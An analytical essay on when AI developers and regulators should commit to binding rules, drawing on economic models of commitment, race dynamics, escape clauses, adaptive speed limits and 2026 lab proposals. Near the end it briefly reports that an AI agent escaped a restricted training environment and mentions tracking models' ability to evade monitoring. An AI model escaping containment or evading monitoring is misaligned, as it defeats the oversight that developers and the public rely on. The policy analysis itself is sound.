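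Suppose a legislature has a draft AI law that would be very hard to repeal and would matter for ten years. Each year, the law will produce 10 units of value more than discretion if the draft is sound and 5 units less if it is flawed. The legislature thinks the draft has a 60% chance of being sound, so adopting it now is worth 10 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5) = 40 units more than discretion.

If the legislature will know in k years whether the draft is sound, it can wait and adopt only a sound law. But suppose that in each of those years it has a probability r of losing the ability to pass any such law. Waiting is then worth

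6 × (10 − k) × (1 − r)^k.

| Yearly chance of losing the option | Wait one year | Wait two years | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| 5% | 51.3 | 43.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 48.6 | 38.9 | 30.6 |
| 20% | 43.2 | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| 30% | 37.8 | 23.5 | 14.4 |

If there is no risk of losing the option to adopt the law later, even a three-year wait is better than adopting it now. At a yearly risk of 10%, a one-year wait is still worthwhile but a two-year wait is not. The highest acceptable risk is about 26% a year if the evidence takes one year, 9% if it takes two, and less than 2% if it takes three.

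The central bank in Haubrich and Ritter's example is even more sensitive to this risk. If each year of discretion carried a 5% chance of permanently losing the option to commit, the bank would prefer discretion in about 19% of years instead of 30%. At 10%, the share would be about 13%. A risk of 3.4% a year would eliminate the bank's extra reluctance to commit, so it would adopt the rule in the first year when the rule was better. The freedom to wait is worth only about 0.15 to the bank, while permanent discretion would leave it about 3.3 worse off.

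A government can sometimes reduce the risk of losing the chance to adopt a rule later without adopting it now. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow all the leading developers together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. That support would take resources now but leave open when to use the tools.

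### Broken promises

A developer that breaks a commitment loses some of the trust it would need to make another. Breaking a commitment is therefore also irreversible, to the extent that trust is slow to return.

In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) studied how the penalty for breaking a commitment affects governments that promise to keep their exchange rate fixed. A government can merely announce the rate, pass a law requiring foreign assets to back its currency, or replace its currency with the dollar. A stronger commitment lowers expected inflation more, but carries a larger penalty if the government breaks it.

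In their model, the government chooses how strongly to commit before it knows how tempting a devaluation will become. The public does not know whether the government is dependable, meaning that it would suffer from breaking its word, or is only imitating a dependable government. Because of this doubt, the economy can suffer even if the government keeps its promise, since people who expected a devaluation will have set wages too high.

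The paper works through a case in which every level of temptation up to some maximum is equally likely. If α is the probability that the public gives to the government's being dependable, the condition for making a full commitment simplifies to

chance of keeping the promise > 3 / [2(1 + α)].

A government that everybody trusts should therefore commit if it has more than a 75% chance of keeping its promise. The required chance rises to 83% if the public is 80% sure that the government will keep its promise, and to 94% if the public is only 60% sure. A developer in the same position that is 90% sure it can keep a promise should commit if public trust is at 80%, but not if an earlier broken promise has reduced that trust to 60%.

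Cukierman and colleagues conclude that the harm from reneging is a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. They will make one only when they have a good chance of keeping it, and by then they may not need it.

Haubrich and Ritter, by contrast, found that how much a bank loses by breaking a rule hardly affects its willingness to adopt one. The two results differ mostly because of how often large shocks occur. In Haubrich and Ritter's example, a shock large enough to make a bank with the rule break it occurs in less than 1% of years, while Cukierman and colleagues treat large shocks as no rarer than small ones. AI developers are probably closer to the second case, given how much language models changed in the two and a half years after Anthropic wrote its first policy.

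Latin American history shows that breaking a strong commitment can do harm, and so can keeping it too long. Chile fixed its peso at 39 to the dollar in June 1979. By 1981 its current account deficit had reached about 17% of national output, but the government kept the rate fixed until June 1982. Output fell by 14% that year, and the central bank's losses then averaged 10% of national output a year until 1985. Cukierman and colleagues think an earlier devaluation would have cost much less. But a fall in the price of copper and tighter foreign lending also contributed to the crisis, and high inflation did not return afterwards.

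Argentina devalued by 25% in 1970, breaking a promise that had become the symbol of its economic programme. Inflation rose from 7% in 1969 to 35% in 1971, and people came to see stable prices as hard to achieve. In 1991 the government made a much stronger commitment by taking away the central bank's power to devalue. By then the government had cut its deficit and sold state companies to show that it had changed, and the public had lived through hyperinflation. Argentina's example suggests that a government can recover its ability to commit, but may need years and difficult reforms.

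Some AI companies may already lack the credibility to make a commitment that others will rely on. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) identifies lack of trust in the industry, including in safety advocates from inside it, as the critical barrier to a pause. A developer with little credibility may have to accept outside inspection or put money at risk before anyone will rely on its next promise.

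### When a rival may act first

A developer that waits may also lose its choice because a competitor acts first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. It describes a "suicide region" in which each rival would deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

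Let V be the value of safe AGI, p the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival. In the simplest case, the winner takes everything. Whoever deploys first can expect

pV − (1 − p)D − I,

while the other can expect −(1 − p)D, because a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Each rival would rather be first than second if V is greater than I/p. The cost of the catastrophe does not appear in this trigger for pre-emption, because it is the same whether a rival leads or follows.

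Deploying is worth the risk to the leader only if V is greater than [I + (1 − p)D]/p. The suicide region lies between this higher threshold and the trigger. Deployment benefits the two rivals together only above a still higher threshold, [I + 2(1 − p)D]/p, which counts the harm to both. With I = 10 and p = 0.8, the thresholds are:

| Cost of catastrophe to each rival | Trigger for pre-emption | Worth the risk to the leader | Worth the risk to both |
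|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

The suicide region widens from 25 to 100 as the cost of catastrophe rises from 100 to 400. It widens because more of the deployments that would happen anyway are not worth their risk, not because either rival deploys sooner.

The result is worse if each rival thinks it is the more careful. Suppose a developer believes that its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, deploying first seems to reduce the developer's expected loss by 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This equals the cost of deployment, so the trigger falls from 12.5 to zero. In this case, a worse catastrophe does lead the developer to deploy sooner.

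Tan's central result depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Take V = 30 and D = 100. Leading is then worth −6 and following −20, so each would rather lead than follow, but if both waited, each would get 0. If a developer thinks its rival will deploy with probability q, waiting is worth −20q, and it should deploy only if q is above 30%. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 200, that threshold rises to 65%, and at 400 to about 83%. A worse potential catastrophe can therefore deter a developer from deploying if it thinks its rival might wait.

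Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. In an earlier model, published by the RAND Corporation in 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon examined the choice before a race begins and found that both sides can stably cooperate if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Much of this disagreement is about whether the rivals can still make a joint commitment.

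Tan also assumes two equal rivals, a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a catastrophe that harms both equally. The thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment and do not include the full value of waiting. The trigger would rise if the loser kept a substantial share of the benefits. In the example with D = 100, a treaty giving the loser 40% of the value of safe AGI would raise it to 62.5, the level at which deployment benefits the two rivals together.

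Liability could have the same effect, because only the developer that deployed would pay. Tan finds that the charge for a catastrophe should be twice its cost to each rival, or 200 in the example. Nobody could collect that charge after a global disaster, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would deter uncertified deployment as much as a 20% chance of paying 200. If the catastrophe were large enough, a developer might be unable to raise even that deposit.

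### Going first

A developer that makes a commitment alone may persuade others to follow. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also reports that after Anthropic agreed on its own to admit independent evaluators, a White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

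In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). These episodes show that rivals may change what they say, but a company gives up much less by making a statement than by delaying training.

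The opposing argument is that a company that stops alone gives its lead to a less careful competitor. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a year-long halt by American companies could erase it. Short delays are less risky but also achieve less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues.

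The writer Scott Alexander opposes telling safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what others do. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that stopping alone would weaken the companies most likely to handle the danger well. Mowshowitz replies that reasonable forms of unilateral restraint could help even if no global pause follows. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) objects that building dangerous AI quickly to stay ahead of worse people amounts to racing. Tan's saviour premium supports this objection, since each rival can believe it is the careful one.

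### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A conditional commitment is meant to avoid both unilateral surrender and an unrestricted race. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander, whose preferences are also conditional. Alexander would prefer a pause by everyone or, failing that, one agreed among the most safety-minded companies.

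If every developer waits for the others to pause, none will. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) therefore proposes that one company pause first and resume training if the others do not follow. During the pause, its researchers could work on safety and products. Lifland similarly proposes that the United States pause to show China that it is serious and, if negotiations fail, resume as slowly as it safely can.

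Pausing first is less risky for a developer that keeps the right to resume. Suppose a mutual pause is worth 9 units to a developer, and each month of pausing alone sets it back 1 unit. A one-month trial is worthwhile if the chance that rivals will join exceeds 10%. A promise to pause for a year whatever rivals do is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 57%. But a short trial may be less persuasive, because rivals can wait for it to end.

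The main weakness of conditional promises is that each party decides for itself whether the condition has been met. A company that does not want to pause can say that verification is inadequate, and one that wants to resume can say that a rival has cheated. Irving notes that these promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they are not used to doing.

Honest mistakes could also end a pause. Suppose two developers have stopped training, and each has a 5% chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed. If a single mistake by either developer ends the agreement, it has a 29% chance of lasting a year. If both instead accepted the judgement of one inspector with a 1% chance per month of making such a mistake, the chance would be 89%.

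Inspection may become harder during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that under a proposed five-year pause between the United States and China, computing power would keep growing even if both sides complied. A secret project could therefore catch up with the paused frontier faster each year, leaving the other side less time to respond. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses could make the agreement last longer.

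## Rules that bind in part: caps, escape clauses, speed limits and expiry dates

Many rules lie between full commitment and full discretion. An agreement to stop training binds its parties only in part if it ends when an inspector reports a breach. A cap on training runs also binds only in part, because it leaves the developer free to choose any smaller run. Such rules differ in which choices they leave open and who makes those choices.

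| Design | What the rule fixes | What it leaves open | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | The largest permitted run | Any smaller run | The developer | The best run turns out to be larger than the cap |
| Escape clause with a penalty | A limit and the price of exceeding it | Whether to pay | The developer | The price is too low, or everyone expects the developer to pay it |
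| Escape clause with an audit | A limit and the standard for exceptions | Whether the evidence meets the standard | An auditor | The auditor cannot interpret the evidence |
| Adaptive speed limit | The method for setting a limit | How high the limit is each year | A regulator | The regulator cannot measure progress or enforce the limit |
| Expiring rule | A limit until a stated date | What happens afterwards | Whoever is in charge on that date | Nobody renews a good rule |

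### Paying to exceed a limit

A cap can do harm if the developer misjudges the range of possible outcomes. In the training-run example, with a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, the average loss was 0.029 over the range the developer expected, but 0.121 if the best size actually ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

An escape clause can remove most of that risk. Suppose the managers may exceed the cap if they pay a penalty. When the best size is 1, they want a run of 1.2, which is 0.4 above the cap, so exceeding it is worth 0.4² = 0.16 to them. A penalty of 0.16 therefore makes them comply whenever the best size is 1 or less, and the loss in the expected range stays at 0.029. When the best size is larger, they pay the penalty and choose a run that is 0.2 too large, which reduces the average loss in the unexpected range from 0.121 to 0.029.

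These figures assume that the penalty is a fine, which costs the managers but not society. If the penalty were a delay that helped nobody, society would lose a further 0.16 in half of the unexpected cases. The average loss would then be 0.109, only slightly less than with no clause. The right penalty also depends on the bias. If commercial pressure raises the bias to 0.4, the managers will pay 0.16 whenever the best size is above 0.8, even in cases that the developer foresaw.

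Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) applies this idea to central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, the penalty would outweigh the benefit of overruling, so the banker sets policy independently. After a large shock, the benefit would outweigh the penalty, so the banker moves policy close enough to what the government wants that it doesn't overrule. The penalty thus limits the government's influence to large shocks, although the government never incurs it in the model.

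A similar arrangement in an AI company might let a safety board block a release unless the chief executive overrules it and publicly explains why. If the chief executive never overrules the board, Lohmann's model suggests that the board may be giving way whenever the pressure is high enough, though outsiders might conclude that it is independent.

### When people expect the exception

Maurice Obstfeld warned in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) that an escape clause with weak credibility can leave everyone worse off than a fixed rule. He considered governments that fix their exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Those wages raise unemployment unless the government devalues, which makes a devaluation more likely.

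Athey and colleagues' simple inflation model can produce the same result. Suppose unemployment is again normally 5%, but an emergency adds 10 percentage points in one year out of ten. The average loss is 22.5 under a rule of zero inflation with no exceptions.

Now suppose the central bank can set the rule aside, but only by taking a penalty of 20 itself, on the same scale. If people expect it to do so only in emergencies, they expect inflation of about 0.8%. The bank will then behave as they expect, and the average loss will be 21.3, slightly lower than under the fixed rule.

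But people may expect the bank to use the clause every year. Expected inflation is then 6%, and holding actual inflation at zero would push unemployment to 11% even in an ordinary year. The bank would gain about 30 by setting the rule aside, which is more than the penalty of 20, so it will use the clause every year, as people expected. The average loss will be 38.3. Raising the penalty to 40 eliminates this outcome and still lets the bank act in an emergency, when it would gain about 62.

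The same could happen to an AI law that requires tests before release but lets the government waive them in an emergency. Developers that expect frequent waivers will not hire enough testers. When their models are ready, insisting on the tests would cause a long delay, so the government will find it hard to refuse a waiver. The government could avoid this by making waivers harder to grant from the beginning, for example by requiring the legislature to vote on each one.

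### Asking for an audit

Managers who pay a penalty still choose a run that is too large, but an audit can also correct the size. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), Marina Halac and Pierre Yared model a rule-maker who can pay to check what a better-informed but biased decision-maker knows. They prove that if the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an audited escape clause. The decision-maker may choose anything up to the threshold, or ask for more, be audited and accept whatever the evidence justifies.

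Suppose the managers with a bias of 0.2 can choose any run up to 0.8 or ask for an audit. An auditor will allow exactly the best size, so the managers benefit from asking only when that size is above 0.8. Not counting the audits themselves, the average loss falls from 0.029 to 0.027 in the expected range and from 0.121 to 0.007 in the unexpected one. If the unexpected range has a 10% chance, the audit clause is worth having as long as each audit adds less than about 0.055 to the loss, which is the loss from a run that misses the best size by 0.23.

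Halac and Yared find that when audits cost more, the best rule may check only mid-sized requests and leave very large ones unchecked, because a decision-maker with a modest case would not want so much. This rule would be dangerous for AI training, where a rival's progress might tempt managers to ask for the largest run whatever their evidence. The simpler rule of auditing every request above the threshold is always best if the rule-maker cannot commit to decisions that it will know to be inefficient after the audit. That inability to commit is probably the more realistic assumption for a regulator.

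An auditor may also find the evidence unclear, as Anthropic did when it could not tell whether its models had crossed its capability thresholds. The rule then needs a default. Refusal by default gives developers a reason to produce better tests, while approval by default gives them a reason to leave the evidence ambiguous.

### Evidence that lasts

Athey and colleagues assumed that this year's news does not help predict next year's. Under that assumption, the best rule is the same every year, and a rule-maker that could start again would choose the same rule. Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (2014) shows that this does not hold when shocks persist.

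Evidence about AI danger usually stays relevant over time. For example, a method for stealing weights that works today will keep working until somebody fixes the weakness. A rule-maker can therefore learn something about next year's safeguards from a report on this year's, and can use this to discourage false reports.

Suppose a regulator allows a larger training run if the developer reports strong safeguards. Managers whose safeguards are weak would gain 4 from a false report. But if a developer reports strong safeguards and an inspection next year finds them weak, it must close its service for several months, which would cost it 5. Safeguards have a 90% chance of staying as they are.

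Managers expect to lose 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if they report falsely, so they will tell the truth. They expect to lose only 0.5 if they truthfully report strong safeguards. If next year's safeguards were equally likely to be strong or weak, regardless of this year's, the expected loss would be 2.5 in both cases. The threat would then fail to deter false reports and would punish honest ones.

But suppose that, by the time of the inspection, the developer can repair the fault in a week. A closure of several months would then do no good, so the regulator will want to waive it. Managers who foresee the waiver will report falsely. The regulator would do better to put the penalty in a contract or statute that it cannot waive, even though it will regret this whenever it has to close a service that is already safe.

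Halac and Yared's example is a government tempted to overspend. The best rule chosen in advance loosens future spending limits after the government reports a great need. This hurts a government that exaggerates more than an honest one, because the exaggerator's real need next year will probably be low and it knows that its successor will waste the extra freedom. But when next year comes, society would rather restore discipline. If the government keeps reporting great needs, the rule can also do lasting damage, because it may force the government to accumulate as much debt as it can.

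### When the penalty has a ceiling

A regulator can rarely impose a penalty large enough to deter every breach. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) models a government that can always break its rule and faces a penalty of limited size, which also hurts society. They find that incentives should be all-or-nothing and that, under a condition on how likely different shocks are, the best rule is a limit with the largest available penalty for exceeding it. The rule should allow for some breaches only if penalties are weak and the shocks that cause breaches are rare.

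Suppose the largest penalty a regulator can impose in the training-run example is 0.09. With a cap of 0.8, the managers will break the rule whenever the best size is above 0.9, which happens one time in ten. The average loss is 0.040, including the penalty's harm to society, so this cap is no better than full discretion. With a cap of 0.9, the managers will always comply, and the average loss is 0.031. The regulator should therefore choose the looser cap, because the penalty is large enough to enforce it.

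If the best size were very rarely close to 1, the tighter cap could be better despite an occasional breach. In both cases, a fine that rose gradually with the size of the breach would be a mistake, because managers could decide that small breaches were worth the fine.

### Speed limits that move with the evidence

AI development involves a long series of decisions, and both regulators and developers learn as it proceeds. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how to regulate a developer under these conditions.

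In the model, a technology has a level, which can represent how capable it is or how widely people use it. In each period the developer can raise the level or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The technology is either beneficial, so a higher level is better, or harmful, so a higher level is worse. Nobody knows which at the start.

The developer and the regulator learn by doing when the level rises and by waiting as time passes. In the model, the two kinds of learning can interact. A side effect may become visible only after people have used a technology at a high level for a long time, and new results may change the meaning of old ones. The developer knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more.

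The regulator works out what level of the technology it would choose in each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That level, which depends on what the regulator has learned by then, becomes the speed limit. The developer may choose any level up to the limit without paying anything, and may not exceed it. The limit can rise after good news and may stay where it is after bad news, but it never falls, because nobody can undo progress the developer has already made.

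Suppose full use of a technology brings a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 50 a year if it is harmful, and half use halves both. The chance of harm is 15%, and the technology matters for two years. If nobody uses it in the first year, the regulator has a 40% chance of discovering any harm before the second year. Half or full use raises that chance to 90%.

| Use in the first year | Expected value in year one | Expected value in year two | Total |
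|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Full | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The regulator should limit the technology to half use in the first year, then allow full use unless it has discovered harm. This limit raises society's expected value from 2 to 4.9, because a developer that would lose only 20 a year from a harmful technology would otherwise go straight to full use. If the developer privately knew from the start whether the technology was harmful, it would use a safe one up to the limit and would not use a harmful one, which would raise the expected value to about 12.8.

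Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that this kind of limit gives the best possible guarantee. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology with its own information, whatever the developer learns privately and however its aims differ from society's within the bounds of the model. No other system of taxes, subsidies and limits can guarantee more, because the developer may have no private information to contribute. The developer is keener than society to go ahead, so it goes slower than the limit only when society would also want it to.

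The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, then of the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit will never give the regulator reason to replace it. At every later stage, no alternative would be at least as good in every case and better in some. The regulator therefore doesn't have to commit to the limit in advance. It can set each period's limit when the time comes, and developers can predict how it will do so.

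Other rules can fail this test. The developer might speed up or slow down to influence the regulator's next decision. The regulator might learn that the situation it was guarding against is impossible, or no longer want to follow through once the technology has advanced. For example, a rule that rewarded the developer for moving up towards the limit could offer the same guarantee at first, but the regulator would later want to remove the reward, because without it the developer would be more willing to stop after bad news.

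This seems to conflict with Halac and Yared's result about persistent shocks, since a technology's harmfulness also persists. One reason for the difference is that Halac and Yared's rule-maker knows how likely each outcome is and can use those probabilities to design threats, which it later regrets. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator doesn't know how the developer learns, so it chooses a rule that works tolerably in the worst case.

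#### Why a tax is not enough

The earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why the regulator needs a hard limit and cannot rely on a tax. The danger is a developer whose optimism keeps growing but stays too weak to justify continuing. In the paper's example, the developer wants to continue if it puts the chance of harm below one in three (about 33%), while society would want it to stop above one in six (about 17%). Suppose the developer's estimate starts at 32% and falls to 20% as the months pass without a disaster. The developer grows more confident and keeps going, even though each step does more expected harm than good because the estimate is still above 17%.

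A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development does not prevent this. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing for a while, and then the absence of bad news keeps it just willing to continue, so society's losses can grow without bound. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic. Their 2024 rule charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further tax up to a hard quota, and forbids development beyond it. If the regulator is also learning, the quota should change as the regulator's own beliefs change, but for no other reason.

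#### What the theorems assume

The 2026 model assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society and whose aims never change. "No advance commitment" therefore means that such a regulator won't be tempted to abandon the limit. A regulator that comes to depend on the industry might still raise the limit too fast. The theorem also doesn't help a developer that sets its own speed limit, because next year's managers will be the people whose bias the limit is supposed to control.

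The model also assumes that a harmful technology hurts the developer at least a little. The managers who would gain 4 by publishing a dangerous model violate this assumption. A limit can still protect society from them. If they always go as far as it allows, the result is the regulator's own plan, worth 4.9 in the example, but society loses the benefit of any private information they have.

Enforcement is perfect in the model, because the penalty for exceeding the limit is infinite and the regulator can see what level the technology has reached. Halac and Yared's result on limited penalties suggests that a real regulator might have to set a looser limit. The model also has only one developer, so the theorems do not cover a race between developers. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should choose them, and how to monitor and enforce them. They do not argue for an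 immediate slowdown. They write that with hindsight the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

Speed limits can give people time to reduce a danger as well as learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a harmful technology that may become safe as researchers develop safeguards or governments build institutions. Both theorems still hold if the regulator's plan accounts for this possibility.

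### Commitments that expire

A rule can also bind completely for a fixed time and then lapse. The ten-year draft AI law discussed earlier, for example, has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 a year and a 40% chance of a loss of 5. In two years the legislature will know whether the law is sound.

If the law expires after two years, it will bring an expected gain of 8 in that time. After that, the legislature can expect a further 48 if it is certain to renew a sound law. If its chance of being able to renew is p, the total is 8 + 48p. It could instead make the law permanent and review it after two years. If its chance of being able to repeal a flawed law is q, the total is 40 + 16q. The expiry date is better only if

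p > (2 + q) / 3.

If the legislature has an even chance of repealing a flawed law, an expiry date is the better choice only if the chance of renewing a sound law is above 83%. An expiry date helps opponents of a law because the law ends if the legislature does nothing. Companies that want to be free of a permanent law must persuade the legislature to act, while companies facing a temporary one only need to delay its renewal.

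Even so, a temporary law can be much better than waiting. If the legislature has a 10% chance each year of losing its ability to pass such a law, waiting two years is worth 38.9, while passing a two-year law now, with an 81% chance of renewal, is worth 46.9.

Hardware could make a temporary commitment hard to break. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor next to each AI chip would monitor the chip's use and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the chip and the processor. An owner could bind its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and choose new rules when the period ended.

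For two rivals that distrust each other, this would be more reassuring than a promise, because neither could restart a forbidden training run during the period. But the owner also couldn't correct a mistake in the rules until they expired. A shorter period reduces that risk but gives the rival less assurance, especially near the end. The two could reduce this problem by renewing early. If they signed a new six-month commitment whenever three months of the old one remained, each would always have at least three months' warning before the other was free.

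Anthropic's new waiting period is a much softer commitment of fixed length. One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's own first step, which is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

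Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Suppose, as Häggström does for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

The value of the wait also depends on what happens during it. Even two weeks would be useful if the company spent them on a test that could lead it to keep the model out of its research. The pledge that Häggström quotes fixes only the length of the wait, so on the fifteenth day the company can go ahead whatever it has found. The pledge would be closer to an adaptive speed limit if the wait lasted until the model passed a stated test.

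### The limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

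OpenAI's proposal outlines an adaptive speed limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

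That is too harsh in one respect, because OpenAI also offered a way to measure progress and published its own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He acknowledges that publishing the scores shows competitors where the company stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

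According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A regulator could use such figures to set a limit, for example by forbidding any model below 0.70 until its developers had shown they could monitor it.

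Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the measure, which he calls pretraining loss, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

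oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train or evaluate a model. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Four OpenAI models illustrate the first objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
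|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss was also a poor guide to capability among Anthropic's models, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

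A limit on loss might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capabilities of reasoning models with public weights improved 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as those of the best such models overall (range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months under the limit. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer reliably, especially if a limit left developers no other way to improve their models, and says the limit could at most halve the pace.

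A fixed limit on loss would allow more and more capability as other methods improved. Ivanov estimates that two years under such a limit would allow about as much progress as one year without it. Any such limit should expire after a short time, so that whoever sets it has to check regularly what models at the permitted loss can do.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can see the technology's level directly, but in practice loss measures only part of it. Anthropic also proposes to track several other things, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule that used all these measures would be harder to game. It would also stop more harmless models, so it would benefit from an audited escape clause for developers that could show a warning was false. Comparing companies would require a common test, because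 each now measures loss with its own code and only the trends are comparable.

The larger difficulty is deciding when to raise the limit. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer could individually adopt the common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop without such a rule. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But an escaped agent is an unusually clear warning, and deciding whether monitoring is good enough will often require judgement. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the limit changes with the regulator's information, so the proposal would come closer to their guarantee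 if an outside body with access to the developer's models judged whether it had reached the milestone.

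## Which AI decisions can be undone

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that once a developer has raised a technology's level, nobody can lower it. This is true of only some AI decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for every customer within hours of a government order, and began restoring them about two weeks later. In November the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its best model, and no government can recall the copies. A rule strict enough for published weights would often be too strict for a model its developer can switch off.

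### Measuring irreversibility

An off switch doesn't make a decision reversible by itself. Somebody also has to notice the mistake and agree to correct it, and the harm continues until the correction is complete. One can therefore measure irreversibility by the share of the harm that would remain even if everyone acted promptly on decisive evidence:

(harm before the evidence + harm during the correction + cost of the correction) / harm if nobody ever corrected the step.

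Evidence is decisive here if it would persuade whoever has the power to undo the step.

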